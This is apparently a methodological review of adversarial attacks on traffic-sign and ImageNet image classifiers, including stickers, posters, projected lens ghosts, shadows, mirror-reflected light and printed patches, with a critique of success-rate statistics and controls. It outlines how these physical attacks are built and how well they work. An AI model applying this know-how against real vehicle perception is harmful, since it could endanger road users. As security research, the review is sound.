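The stationary trial has 15 camera positions: five angles from 0° to 60° at 5 feet, three angles at 10 feet, two each at 15 and 20 feet, and straight ahead only at 25, 30 and 40 feet. Let $c_{d,g}$ be the clean photograph from distance $d$ and angle $g$, $a_{d,g}$ the photograph of the altered sign from the same position, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $y^*$ the target label. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The success rate is a conditional targeted ASR, which counts only positions where the classifier labels the clean photograph correctly:

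$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\sum_{d,g}\mathbb{1}\{f(a_{d,g})=y^*\ \text{and}\ f(c_{d,g})=y\}}{\sum_{d,g}\mathbb{1}\{f(c_{d,g})=y\}}$$

For LISA-CNN, all 15 positions count, so its rates are simply shares of 15.

Eykholt and colleagues altered signs in two ways. They printed posters of signs with faint changes, either across the whole face of a stop sign or only on the arrow of a right-turn sign. They also put stickers that look like graffiti or abstract art on a real stop sign. The table shows how many photographs at each distance received the target label, based on the label the researchers list for each position.

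| Distance | Positions | Stop poster, LISA-CNN | Right-turn poster, LISA-CNN | Graffiti stickers, LISA-CNN | Art stickers, LISA-CNN | Art stickers, GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ft | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 ft | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 ft | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 ft | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25–40 ft | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Targeted ASR | 15 | 100% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 80% |
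| Any wrong label | 15 | 100% | 100% | 73.3% | 100% | 86.7% |

The graffiti stickers failed mostly at close range. They produced the target label in one of five photographs at 5 feet and in all seven from 15 feet or more. Their overall rate of 66.7% therefore depends on how many positions the grid has at each distance. If each of the seven distances had equal weight, the rate would be 84%. The art stickers succeeded in every photograph on LISA-CNN, but sometimes only narrowly. At 5 feet and 45°, the classifier gave the target label a score of 0.37 and "stop" a score of 0.31. A second photograph from that position might well have been classified as "stop".

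Distances are also hard to compare across studies unless the signs are the same size. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, printed signs with altered edges on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight ahead and at 15° to either side. Their classifiers labelled all the clean photographs correctly. The untargeted ASR was 78.3% on the network used to optimise the attack, close to the 80% that RP2 reached on GTSRB-CNN. But a sheet of A4 is 21 cm wide, and the RP2 stop sign was 76 cm. A sign on A4 seen from 1.5 metres looks about as large as that stop sign from 18 feet, so the comparison covers less than half of the RP2 range. To match RP2's 40 feet, Ji and colleagues would have had to photograph their signs from about 3.4 metres.

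### Filming from a moving car

For the drive-by tests, Eykholt and colleagues mounted a phone on a car and started recording about 250 feet from the sign. They drove straight towards it at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame.

| Alteration of the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary targeted ASR | Drive-by targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Art stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
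| Art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The often quoted success rates of 100% and 84.8% are for the art stickers on LISA-CNN, the first from the 15 stationary photographs and the second from the drive-by video. Neither applies to the graffiti stickers or the right-turn poster, which have no drive-by results. Eykholt and colleagues do not say how many frames they classified, but a rate of 84.8% requires at least 33.

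The stationary and drive-by tests differ in distance at least as much as in motion, so the fall from 100% to 84.8% may not be due to motion alone. The stationary grid ends at 40 feet and the drive starts at 250, so at a steady speed 84% of the frames would come from distances that the grid does not include. The choice of frames seems to matter less, because using every fifteenth frame instead of every tenth made no significant difference.

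Cropping also affects the ASR. Eykholt and colleagues cropped every photograph by hand to match the images used in the optimisation. When they cropped the art-sticker photographs at random instead, keeping most or all of the sign in view, the targeted ASR fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers gave a wrong label of any kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Poor cropping alone may have caused some of these errors, since the paper reports no results for randomly cropped photographs of clean signs.

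The drive-by test in *Rogue Signs* (2018) used a detector to find signs by their shape and a classifier to label them. A car approached printed signs from about 80 feet at roughly 10 miles per hour, and the researchers passed every fifth frame to the system. Of the frames in which the detector found a sign, altered traffic signs received the target label in 95.74%, custom-made signs in 95.24%, and altered logos in 56.60%. *DARTS* (2018) also counts only frames in which the detector found a sign, and it averages three runs. It suggests that the logo in its own drive-by test did worse because the logo's target label was harder to reach.

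Counting only detected frames can raise the ASR considerably. Suppose a video has 40 usable frames, the detector finds the sign in 20 of them, and the classifier gives the target label in 19. The ASR is 95% of detected frames but 47.5% of all frames. In the other 20 frames, the sign may have been too far away to matter, or the alteration may have hidden it from the detector, which would be a different kind of failure. Driving the same route with an unaltered sign would help to tell these cases apart.

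Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, found targeted success rates from 0% to 100% under similar filming conditions. They pinned printed stop signs to a white wall and moved a camera towards them, testing a subtle and a conspicuous alteration on each of six classifiers. On one classifier, both alterations worked digitally, with confidence of 89% and nearly 100%, but failed in every frame of the video. They note that the changes were almost invisible in print. As a control, they filmed an original stop sign, which never received the target label. This shows that the target label did not appear by accident, but it does not give the classifiers' clean accuracy, because they could still have given the original sign another wrong label.

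### GRAPHITE and the effect of light

In *GRAPHITE*, Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020) used the RP2 grid without its most oblique position and repeated the test in three kinds of light. Their attack needs less information than RP2 because it uses only the label the classifier returns for each altered image. It took an average of about 131,000 queries for the two main targets. The classifier has the same design as GTSRB-CNN.

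A real stop sign with stickers on it was photographed five times from each of 14 positions, giving 70 photographs in each kind of light. A clean stop sign was photographed in the same way, and the classifier labelled at least 95.7% of those photographs correctly in each kind of light. The "simulated" column in the table gives the digital success rate over 100 random changes of view, brightness and focus.

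| Target label | Simulated | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors | Drive-by (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed Limit 30 | 86% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% | 97.5% (40) |
| Pedestrians | 79% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 82.1% (39) |
| Turn Left Ahead | 80% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0% | 19% (42) |

All three attacks start from the same stop sign and use the same method. Their success rates in simulation are within seven points of each other, so the simulation does not predict that one will fail completely outdoors. The overall success rate also depends heavily on the choice of targets. The main part of the paper covers the first two, with 399 successes in 420 photographs (95%). Including the third, which is in an appendix, lowers the rate to 76% (477 of 630).

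Feng and colleagues noticed that a blue area over the letter "P" looked very different in the photographs from the digital design. They had trouble printing blue, and their simulation had a gap at exactly this colour. To imitate changes in light, it raised every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to some power $\gamma$. This leaves 0 and 1 unchanged whatever the power is:

$$(0,\,0,\,1)^{\gamma}=(0,\,0,\,1)$$

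Pure blue therefore looked equally bright in every simulated light, and the optimisation had no reason to prepare for sunlight on it.

To test this explanation, Feng and colleagues digitally darkened the outdoor photographs and classified them again. The success rate rose from 0% to 52.9% (37 of 70). Lowering the brightness and raising the contrast of the drive-by frames increased the rate from 19% to 47.6%.

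The darkened photographs reached 52.9%, close to the 55.7% indoors, which suggests that brightness explains most of the gap between indoors and outdoors. Poor printing alone can't explain that gap, assuming that the team used the same stickers in both places, but it may explain part of the earlier drop from 80% in simulation to 55.7% indoors. The evidence for attributing the drops this way is fairly weak, because darkening changes the whole picture and not just the blue area, and Feng and colleagues do not report how it affects photographs of the clean sign or of the other two attacks. The 52.9% is also not a physical success rate, because no camera took those darker pictures. Still, it suggests that a camera with a different exposure setting could have given a very different result from the same sign in the same sunlight.

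The other two attacks worked best outdoors, where they succeeded in every photograph, so sunlight does not weaken physical attacks in general. The effect of light depends on how it changes the colours an attack relies on, so a success rate measured in one kind of light may be too high or too low for another.

Few trials describe the lighting precisely enough to reproduce. Eykholt and colleagues did not control it, and Feng and colleagues describe it only in words. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports an average of 1,000 lux on the surface of the sign in its indoor trial. Direct sunlight can be a hundred times as bright. The attack uses infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras record. As a control, the researchers lit the sign with an infrared spot without the adversarial pattern and checked that the classifier still gave the correct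 label.

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) has a similar control. Its attack places a rotating infrared display in front of a real sign, and the camera photographs the sign from 5 to 20 metres. With the display's lights off, both classifiers labelled the speed limit sign correctly in every photograph, so the display itself was not enough to cause the errors. The RP2 and GRAPHITE trials lack the equivalent control, a plain sticker of the same size.

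### A defence tested at four distances

Researchers still use RP2 to test defences. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) proposes a training method called LAMDA. While the network learns to recognise signs, LAMDA also pushes its internal representation of each picture towards a written description of features such as the sign's shape, colours and symbols. The text is needed only during training, which includes no attacked images.

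The physical trial of LAMDA used photographs of a real Speed Limit 35 sign, taken from 76, 203, 292 and 458 cm. Two printed horizontal bars covered about 19% of the sign's surface. Four network architectures classified the photographs, once with ordinary training and once with LAMDA. The ordinary networks gave the correct label in 6 of 16 cases and the LAMDA networks in 12 of 16, so the raw untargeted attack success rate fell from 62.5% to 25%.

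This was a transfer attack, because MohajerAnsari and colleagues had optimised the bars on a different network. An attacker with access to the defended network might do better, but the researchers leave that test to future work. They also report no photographs of the clean sign or of the sign with plain bars. The ordinary networks classify at least 98.5% of LISA test images correctly, so they would probably have read the clean sign correctly. The lack of a comparison with plain bars is a bigger concern, since anything that covers a fifth of a speed limit sign might make its number harder to read. The defence may have helped the networks read partly covered signs in general, rather than resist the optimised pattern.

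LAMDA's 37.5-point improvement in the physical test is surprisingly large, about nine times its average improvement in digital tests with RP2 patches on LISA images. In those tests, it raised the accuracy of the same four architectures by 2.1 to 7.9 points, with an average of 4.1. The defence may work much better on real photographs than on digital images, or these photographs may have happened to suit it. The 16 physical cases come from only four photographs, each shown to four networks.

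### Confidence intervals

A success rate from a small number of photographs is only an estimate of the rate that a much longer trial would find. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that long-run rate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated trials. For a perfect score, the lower end is easy to work out. If each photograph has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of 15 successes in 15 photographs is $p^{15}$. The lower end of the interval is the value of $p$ at which this chance is only 2.5%:

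$$p^{15}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.025^{1/15}\approx 0.78$$

(The figure is 2.5% rather than 5% because the method allows 2.5% error in each direction.) An attack that fails in more than a fifth of photographs could therefore still score perfectly on the RP2 grid. The other stationary results are even less certain.

| Successes out of 15 | ASR | 95% interval if the photographs are independent |
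|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 78% to 100% |
| 12 | 80% | 52% to 96% |
| 11 | 73.3% | 45% to 92% |
| 10 | 66.7% | 38% to 88% |

With intervals this wide, the grid can't rank attacks whose scores are close. Even the gap between the art stickers' 15 successes on LISA-CNN and the graffiti stickers' 10 is not quite conclusive. The art stickers did better at five positions and the graffiti stickers at none. If the two were equally good and each difference were a coin toss, one or the other would win all five 6.25% of the time.

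The intervals cover only chance variation among a few photographs taken under similar conditions. Eykholt and colleagues chose their camera positions deliberately, so the interval for the stop-sign poster doesn't estimate the attack's success rate at 100 feet or in heavy rain.

### Photographs that are not independent

The calculation above assumes that every photograph adds new information. Five photographs from the same tripod position add less than five photographs from different positions, because they share the view and much of the light. If a trial has $n$ photographs in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group, the number of independent photographs that would carry about the same information is

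$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

GRAPHITE has 70 photographs, five from each of 14 positions. If results within a position were unrelated, the effective sample size would be 70, and a perfect outdoor score would have a lower bound of 95%. If all five photographs from a position always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 14 and the lower bound 77%. A correlation of 0.5 gives an effective sample size of about 23 and a lower bound of 85%. The published totals are limited evidence of the actual correlation. The Speed Limit 30 attack succeeded in 66 of 70 photographs with the indoor lights on. Since 66 is not a multiple of five, results must have differed within at least one position. Results for each position would show how
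 strongly they are correlated.

The problem is worse in the four-distance trial of LAMDA. If we treat its 16 cases as independent, the interval for accuracy is 15% to 65% with ordinary training and 48% to 93% with LAMDA. But all four networks classify the same photographs, so blur or glare on the bars in one photograph could affect all four results. It is safer to compare the two kinds of training photograph by photograph. At best, more networks would then be right with LAMDA than without it on all four photographs. If the defence had no effect and each photograph were equally likely to favour either kind of training, all four would still favour the same kind 12.5% of the time. Four photographs are therefore too few to reach the usual 5% threshold with this test, however well the defence performs. To reach it, the trial would need more photographs rather than more networks.

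Neighbouring video frames are even more alike. In the *Rogue Signs* drive, the car moved only about two and a half feet between classified frames. The frames from a single drive also share one print, one camera and nearly the same light. Forty frames from one approach can show in some detail how the result changes with distance, but they give little evidence of how it would change on another day.

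In the GRAPHITE drive-by test for Turn Left Ahead, the successes were strongly clustered. After Feng and colleagues adjusted the brightness and contrast, 20 of the 42 frames were successes, including all of the last 11. If the 20 successes had been scattered at random over the video, the chance of this would be about 1 in 25,000. The clustering matters for safety as well as for statistics, because a car that takes a majority vote over its most recent frames would have misread the sign throughout the end of the approach, even though fewer than half of all frames were successes.

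The remedy is to treat each drive as one unit. A team can repeat the drive toward the sign several times, ideally with new prints and in different light, calculate a success rate for each drive, and base the confidence interval on how much those rates vary. The three runs in *DARTS* are a step toward this, although an interval from three values would be very wide.

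## The same attack tested on several datasets

Each of the physical trials so far used one kind of image, either traffic signs or the objects and animals of ImageNet. Some teams have run the same attack against classifiers trained on different datasets. Comparing their results should show how much the success rate depends on what the classifier has learned to recognise, but the comparison is hard to interpret, partly because most of the tests were run on a computer and not with physical objects.

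### Light patterns projected into a camera

When a bright light shines into a lens, some of it bounces between the pieces of glass and lands elsewhere on the sensor as a coloured blotch called a ghost. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) used a projector as the light, so that the ghost carried a pattern, and lined it up with an object in the picture without touching the object itself. The camera's automatic exposure helps the attack by darkening the whole picture in response to the extra light, which makes the real object fainter.

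The tests covered two goals, both targeted. A creation attack makes the classifier report a chosen sign when there is only a dark background. An alteration attack makes it assign a different, chosen label to a real, printed sign. Each photograph is one trial.

The farther away the projector is, the fewer pattern pixels fit into the ghost. In their first test, Man and colleagues projected a shrunken picture of the target sign, without using any knowledge of the classifier. They had trained that classifier on eight sign types from LISA. In the table, "digital" means they added the pattern to the image file.

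| Distance | Pattern | Creation: digital / camera | Alteration: digital / camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 × 32 | 98% / 41% | 95% / 33% |
| 2 m | 16 × 16 | 98% / 36% | 88% / 33% |
| 3 m | 8 × 8 | 80% / 34% | 67% / 34% |
| 4 m | 4 × 4 | 36% / 15% | 28% / 10% |
| 5 m | 2 × 2 | 14% / 10% | 13% / 0% |

The number of classes affects a targeted ASR even when the attack does nothing. With eight labels, a classifier that ignored the pattern would still output the target in 12.5% of creation trials, if each sign is the target equally often. The 10% at five metres is below this rate, so it is no evidence that the attack had any effect. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the rate would be 0.1%.

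(The distances may also be pessimistic. By the formula in *GhostImage*, the number of pattern pixels per side falls in proportion to distance, which would leave five or six per side at five metres instead of two.)

### Which threshold belongs to which dataset

Man and colleagues then optimised the patterns with full access to the classifier and tested this version of the attack on three datasets. For most of these tests they used what they call emulation, in which a model of the projector and camera computes the picture that the camera would take, and the classifier labels that picture.

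| Dataset | Goal | Pattern | Emulated ASR | ASR with a real camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, 8 signs | Creation | 32 × 32 to 2 × 2 | 100% throughout | 100% at 1 m, somewhat lower farther away |
| LISA, 8 signs | Alteration | 8 × 8 | 75% | Lower than for creation, mainly from 3 m |
| CIFAR-10 | Creation and alteration | 32 × 32 to 2 × 2 | Described as higher than on LISA | Not tested |
| ImageNet | Creation and alteration | 15 × 15 or finer | Nearly 100% | Not tested |
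| ImageNet | Creation and alteration | 10 × 10 or coarser | Falls sharply | Not tested |
| ImageNet | Untargeted alteration | 1 × 1 | 50% | Not tested |
| ImageNet | Untargeted alteration | 2 × 2 | 80% | Not tested |
| ImageNet | Untargeted alteration | 3 × 3 or finer | 100% | 100% at 3 × 3, on six images |

The drop between 15 × 15 and 10 × 10 patterns occurs in targeted attacks on ImageNet. Readers can easily mistake it for a CIFAR-10 result because Man and colleagues plot both datasets on one axis, with 8 × 8 patterns for CIFAR-10 at the same position as 15 × 15 patterns for ImageNet. On LISA, emulated creation attacks had no such threshold and worked even with four blocks of colour.

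Man and colleagues suspect that coarse patterns fail on ImageNet because they leave too few values to adjust. A 10 × 10 pattern with three colour channels has only 300 values with which to make the classifier choose one particular label out of 1,000. The untargeted test, where any wrong label counts as a success, supports this. There, 3 × 3 patterns with only 27 values always succeeded, so in this case the goal of the attack mattered far more than the dataset.

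They also conclude that the attack succeeds more often on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on LISA, and suggest this is because images within a class vary more. Two photographs of cats differ more than two photographs of stop signs, so a classifier may classify cats with less confidence. They may be right, but the results only partly support the conclusion. Emulated creation attacks on LISA already had a 100% success rate, so the rate on CIFAR-10 could only be higher for alteration attacks. On ImageNet, the conclusion holds for fine patterns and for untargeted attacks, but the LISA attacks were all targeted.

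### Whether emulation can replace the camera

Man and colleagues justify using emulation alone for CIFAR-10 and most of ImageNet by pointing out that emulation and experiment gave similar success rates on LISA. Whether that argument holds depends on what the model includes. Let $x$ be the colour value of a pixel on the real object, $g$ the value that the ghost adds after correction for the colours of the projector and camera, $E_a$ the surrounding light and $E_p$ the projector light that reaches the camera. The computed pixel is then

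$$y=\frac{E_a}{E_a+E_p}\,(x+g)$$

The fraction represents the automatic exposure. With the paper's example values of 300 lux of room light and 400 lux from the projector, the camera dims the real object to 43% of its normal brightness. In noon sunlight of 40,000 lux, the camera would dim it only to 99% with the same projector.

The model leaves out blur, although Man and colleagues can see it in the real pictures. Blur did little harm on LISA, perhaps because the finer patterns optimised for LISA look roughly like the target signs and stay recognisable when blurred. The patterns optimised for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet look more or less random. Kurakin and colleagues found that printing and photographing destroys fine, irregular changes first, so blur probably matters most for these two datasets, where nobody checked the emulation.

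The agreement on LISA is also weaker evidence than it seems. For creation attacks, the emulated success rate is 100% at every resolution, and a model that always predicts success will agree with any experiment in which the attack usually succeeds. Man and colleagues ran a better test, with the same dataset and classifier but a camera for which the model was not fitted. Creation attacks succeeded in 75% of trials at one metre, 46% at two, 34% at three and 12.5% at four. This camera's ghosts held only 16 × 16 pixels at one metre, and its automatic exposure was not working, so several things had changed at once. Still, the emulation for the original camera gives 100% at 16 × 16 and at every coarser resolution. If a different camera can lower the success rate to 25 points below the emulated rate at one metre, and much further at longer distances, a different dataset might too.

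In one small ImageNet test, the team showed six pictures on a monitor in front of a home security camera and projected ten 3 × 3 patterns for each. The success rate was 100% for every picture, as predicted in emulation. But the attack was untargeted, and the team reports no results for the displayed pictures without a pattern, so some of the wrong labels may have come from the monitor. The study reports no camera results for targeted attacks on ImageNet or for any attacks on CIFAR-10.

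The success rate was lower outside the laboratory. Man and colleagues put the camera on the bonnet of a car near a stop sign, with the projector about four metres from the camera. The overall targeted ASR was 51% at dusk and 42.9% at night, which they describe as 30% lower than in the laboratory at the same distance. This implies a laboratory rate between 73% and 81% if they mean percentage points, or between 61% and 73% if they mean a relative drop. The 30% figure excludes the noon test, in which every attack failed. They attribute the drop to less predictable conditions outdoors and to their model of the projector and camera, which they had fitted indoors and did not adjust.

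The outdoor average hides a sharp difference between target labels. Both at dusk and at night, the attack succeeded in 100% of trials when the target was "yield", "added lane" or "pedestrian crossing", so testing only those three would have given a success rate of 100%. A stop sign has seven possible wrong labels in this eight-sign classifier, and the overall rate at night was 42.9%, or three sevenths, so it seems that the other four targets never worked at night.

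### Shadows on American and German signs

LISA and GTSRB are more comparable than LISA and ImageNet, since both contain traffic signs. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) attacked classifiers for each dataset with a triangular shadow across the sign. The attack needs only the classifier's scores. A search program tries different triangles and keeps those that lower the score of the correct label. The attack is untargeted, and the published rate is a raw ASR over all test images.

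The digital test darkens the triangle by multiplying its lightness by a number $k$, so a smaller $k$ means a darker shadow. The main results use $k = 0.43$, the average in a public collection of shadow photographs.

| Lightness factor $k$ | LISA | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 97.4% |
| 0.43 | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| 0.60 | 88.8% | 80.4% |
| 0.70 | 72.7% | 66.7% |

The attack's success rate is higher on LISA than on GTSRB at all twelve values of $k$ that Zhong and colleagues tried. But shadow strength, which $k$ sets, affects the rate more than the dataset does. The rate on LISA at $k$ = 0.60 is lower than the rate on GTSRB at $k$ = 0.43, so two papers that each used one dataset and one shadow strength could easily have found the opposite order.

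The physical tests used only American signs. Outdoors, the team shaded a Speed Limit 25 sign with a piece of cardboard and moved a camera towards it. The classifier mislabelled all 220 frames, 95.9% of them as Speed Limit 35. In a dark stairwell, the team cast the shadow with a flashlight and filmed four speed limit signs for 100 frames each. The raw ASR was 100% for three signs and 95% for the other. Zhong and colleagues describe no matching videos of the signs without a shadow. This matters little for the outdoor test, but a dark stairwell could cause errors by itself.

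The tests on German signs were all digital, including a simulation of how a fixed piece of cardboard would shade the signs as the sun moves. The 90.5% success rate on GTSRB therefore has no matching physical result, although it appears in the same sentence of the paper's abstract as the result for a moving camera.

### Sunlight from a mirror

*RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite order for the two sign datasets. RFLA, short for Reflected Light Attack, uses a mirror to throw a coloured patch of sunlight onto the object. In the digital tests, a search program chooses the patch's position, shape, colour and transparency. The ImageNet column in the table averages results from six networks, each tested on 1,000 images. The other two columns come from 200 images of stop signs.

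| Shape of the light | ImageNet | LISA | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 98.0% | 68.5% | 100% |
| Rectangle | 99.2% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Pentagon | 99.4% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Hexagon | 99.5% | 97.5% | 100% |

The gap in attack success rate between LISA and GTSRB is 31.5 points with a triangle but only 2.5 with a hexagon. Wang and colleagues suggest that shapes with more corners cover more of the sign. If so, the gap mostly reflects how close the attack is to its maximum success rate, since a strong enough attack makes all datasets look equally vulnerable.

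All of these rates are for untargeted attacks. When Wang and colleagues targeted one particular wrong label on one of the ImageNet networks, the ASR for triangles fell from 98.1% to 17.8%, and no shape exceeded 22.7%.

The physical rates come only from ImageNet pictures. The team printed six images, lit each with a rectangle of light in each of eight colours in turn, and photographed them from two metres, giving 48 photographs per light source. The attack success rate was 81.25% in sunlight and 87.5% with a flashlight. The team also shows example photographs of traffic signs but reports no success rate for them.

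Wang and colleagues chose the light patches for one network, yet two other networks had the same physical ASR. They take this as a sign that reflected light transfers well between models. But in the digital test, rectangles optimised on that same network succeeded in only 44% to 45% of cases on the other two. It would be odd for a transfer attack to do almost twice as well after printing and photography. Perhaps the six images were easy, or the networks misread some of the prints even without reflected light. The study has no photographs of unlit prints, which would have settled this. Because the 48 photographs show only six images, one easily misread image adds eight successes.

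### Earlier attacks under one protocol

Wang and colleagues also reran three earlier attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images and six networks. The test was digital, but it removed the differences in images, models and success criterion that make most comparisons between papers unreliable.

| Attack | What it adds to the image | Average untargeted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| TPA | A textured patch | 39.1% |
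| DAPatch | A patch whose shape the program also optimises | 71.9% |
| Bezier | A thin curve | 76.0% |
| RFLA, line | A thin straight line | 77.9% |
| RFLA, triangle | A translucent triangle | 98.0% |
| RFLA, hexagon | A translucent hexagon | 99.5% |

The fairest comparison is between the two thin lines, where the new attack gains only two points. For the patches, the team ran the older methods with their default settings and got lower rates than the original papers reported. Wang and colleagues suggest that TPA may need two or more patches, covering 8% of the image. Their limits for RFLA allow a rectangle to cover up to 32% of a square image, though the colour is never fully opaque.

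A control in the appendix of *RFLA* shows that much of the advantage comes from these generous limits. A program that tried white triangles at random, without learning from earlier attempts, reached 81.5% on average, higher than any of the three earlier attacks. So even under a shared protocol, comparing attacks is fair only if they are allowed to change a similar amount of the picture and make a similar number of attempts.

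### What changes along with the dataset

The shadow attack's success rate is 98.2% on LISA and 90.5% on GTSRB, with the same shadow strength, search settings and goal. But the two tests differ in at least five ways that could contribute to the gap of about eight points. The LISA test covers 16 types of sign and the GTSRB test covers 43. The photographs come from different countries and cameras, and differ in size. The two networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, have different designs, as in the RP2 trials. Clean accuracy also differs slightly.

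Some of these differences can be ruled out as the main cause. The GTSRB classifier makes slightly more mistakes on clean images (1.0% against 0.4%), which would raise its raw ASR rather than lower it. Its 43 classes should also give an untargeted attack more ways to succeed than 16 would. The networks, the photographs and the mix of signs also differ, and the figures don't let us separate their effects. This is clearer when the mirror attack's results are compared with the shadow attack's.

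| | Shadow, LISA | Shadow, GTSRB | RFLA, LISA | RFLA, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital ASR with a triangle | 98.2% | 90.5% | 68.5% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy | 99.6% | 99.0% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Signs attacked | 16 types | 43 types | Stop signs | Stop signs |
| What counts as success | Wrong label | Wrong label | Changed label | Changed label |

GTSRB classifiers were harder to fool than LISA classifiers under only one of the two attacks, so the order depends on the attack, the signs, or how each team trained its networks. The difference in how the teams count successes probably matters little here. Wang and colleagues count any change from the clean image's label, which would include corrections of earlier mistakes. On GTSRB, such corrections could occur on only about 5% of images if stop signs are typical of the test set.

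The choice of signs can change the ASR considerably, even within one dataset. Man and colleagues report emulated results for every pair of signs at 8 × 8. The attack worked on all seven other signs when the target label was "stop", but on two of the seven when it was "school". Leaving the school sign out of the average, both as an object and as a target, would raise the ASR from 75% to 83% with the same classifier and attack.

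Papers that use LISA also differ in the signs they select, from Man and colleagues' eight types to the 17 in the RP2 trials, and the classifiers' clean accuracy ranges from 91% to 100%. When results come from different papers, such differences, which are unrelated to the photographs in the dataset, may account for some of the apparent dataset effect.

Zhong and colleagues' test of a defence provides the strongest evidence that training matters. They retrained both networks on the same photographs, with random shadows added, and repeated the digital attack.

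| | LISA | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| ASR with ordinary training | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ASR after training with random shadows | 59.1% | 74.4% |
| Clean accuracy after retraining | 99.6% | 98.9% |

Retraining barely changed clean accuracy, but it lowered the attack success rate by 39 points on LISA and by 16 on GTSRB. The rate had been eight points higher on LISA before retraining, so the order of the datasets reversed. A published difference of eight points between two datasets is therefore better described as a difference between two trained classifiers.

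To isolate the effect of the dataset, a team would have to train the same network design several times on each dataset, because two networks trained on identical data can also differ in how easily an attack fools them. Both datasets would need the same number of classes and the same image size, and the team would have to attack only signs that appear in both. For a physical trial, the team could photograph one altered stop sign and give the same photographs to all the networks, provided that both training sets contain stop signs of that design. Any systematic difference in ASR would then have to come from training.

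## The same patches tested on many models

Digital patch benchmarks make it easy to test many classifiers on exactly the same attacked images. Researchers optimise a few adversarial patches once, paste them into dataset images, and run the resulting files through each classifier. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) did this with ten patches and 127 ImageNet classifiers.

### How ImageNet-Patch works

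Each patch is a square of 50 × 50 pixels in an image of 224 × 224, or 5% of the area, and has its own target label, such as "banana", "plate" or "electric guitar". Pintor and colleagues optimised every patch on three networks at once (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), because a pattern that fools several networks is more likely to fool others too. Let $\delta$ be the patch, $x_j$ one of 20 training images, $\theta_m$ one of the three networks, $y_t$ the target label and $A$ a random rotation and shift. $x_j\oplus A\delta$ is the image with the moved patch pasted in, and the loss $L$ is high when the network gives the target label a low probability. The program looks for

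$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{A\sim T}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{20}L(x_j\oplus A\delta,\;y_t;\;\theta_m)\right]$$

This is EOT applied to the patch alone. In each of 5,000 rounds, the program rotates the patch by up to 22.5°, shifts it by up to 68 pixels from the centre along each axis, and pastes it into the training images. It then adjusts the patch using the summed losses of the three networks.

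Pintor and colleagues then pasted each finished patch into 5,000 other images, again with random rotations and shifts, which gave 50,000 patched images. For each classifier they report the clean accuracy, the accuracy with the patch, and the targeted ASR, which is the share of all patched images that receive the target label.

They give exact figures for 15 of the classifiers, three in each of five groups. In the table, the accuracies are group averages, and the other two columns show the lowest and highest value in each group.

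| Group | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Attack gain (points) | Targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to optimise the patches | 61.3% | 16.5% | 40.8–48.6 | 25.6–61.0% |
| Ordinary training | 71.0% | 47.4% | 19.6–28.4 | 1.7–10.6% |
| Adversarial training | 60.0% | 45.5% | 13.0–15.5 | 0.3–0.5% |
| Trained with altered images or designed for shifts | 67.3% | 43.9% | 13.7–37.5 | 2.0–9.3% |
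| Trained on far more data | 79.5% | 66.9% | 6.4–22.8 | 0.8–10.4% |

(In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked images as well as, or instead of, clean ones.)

The patches cause many errors on networks that were not used to optimise them, but these networks seldom predict the target label, though it often ranks near the top. GoogLeNet, a normally trained network, ranked the target label first in 9.0% of images, in the top five in 32.6% and in the top ten in 48.2%. The adversarially trained networks ranked it in the top ten in at most 5.1% of images.

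The choice of measure can reverse the order of two classifiers. One of the adversarially trained networks mislabelled 61.5% of the patched images, compared with 53.1% for GoogLeNet, so adversarial training looks harmful by raw untargeted ASR. Yet the network's relative accuracy loss was smaller, at 28% compared with 33%. The measures disagree because raw ASR also counts images that were misclassified without the patch, and the network classified only 53.5% of the clean images correctly, compared with 69.7% for GoogLeNet.

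Pintor and colleagues plot the results for all 127 classifiers and describe the trends. As a control, they also tested patches with random patterns instead of optimised ones. A classifier's accuracy under random patches followed almost directly from its clean accuracy. This relationship was weaker for the optimised patches, and adversarially trained classifiers kept more accuracy than the trend predicted. Networks trained on extra data did too, but by a smaller margin. The control results appear only in charts, so readers cannot subtract the effect of covering part of the image from a particular network's result.

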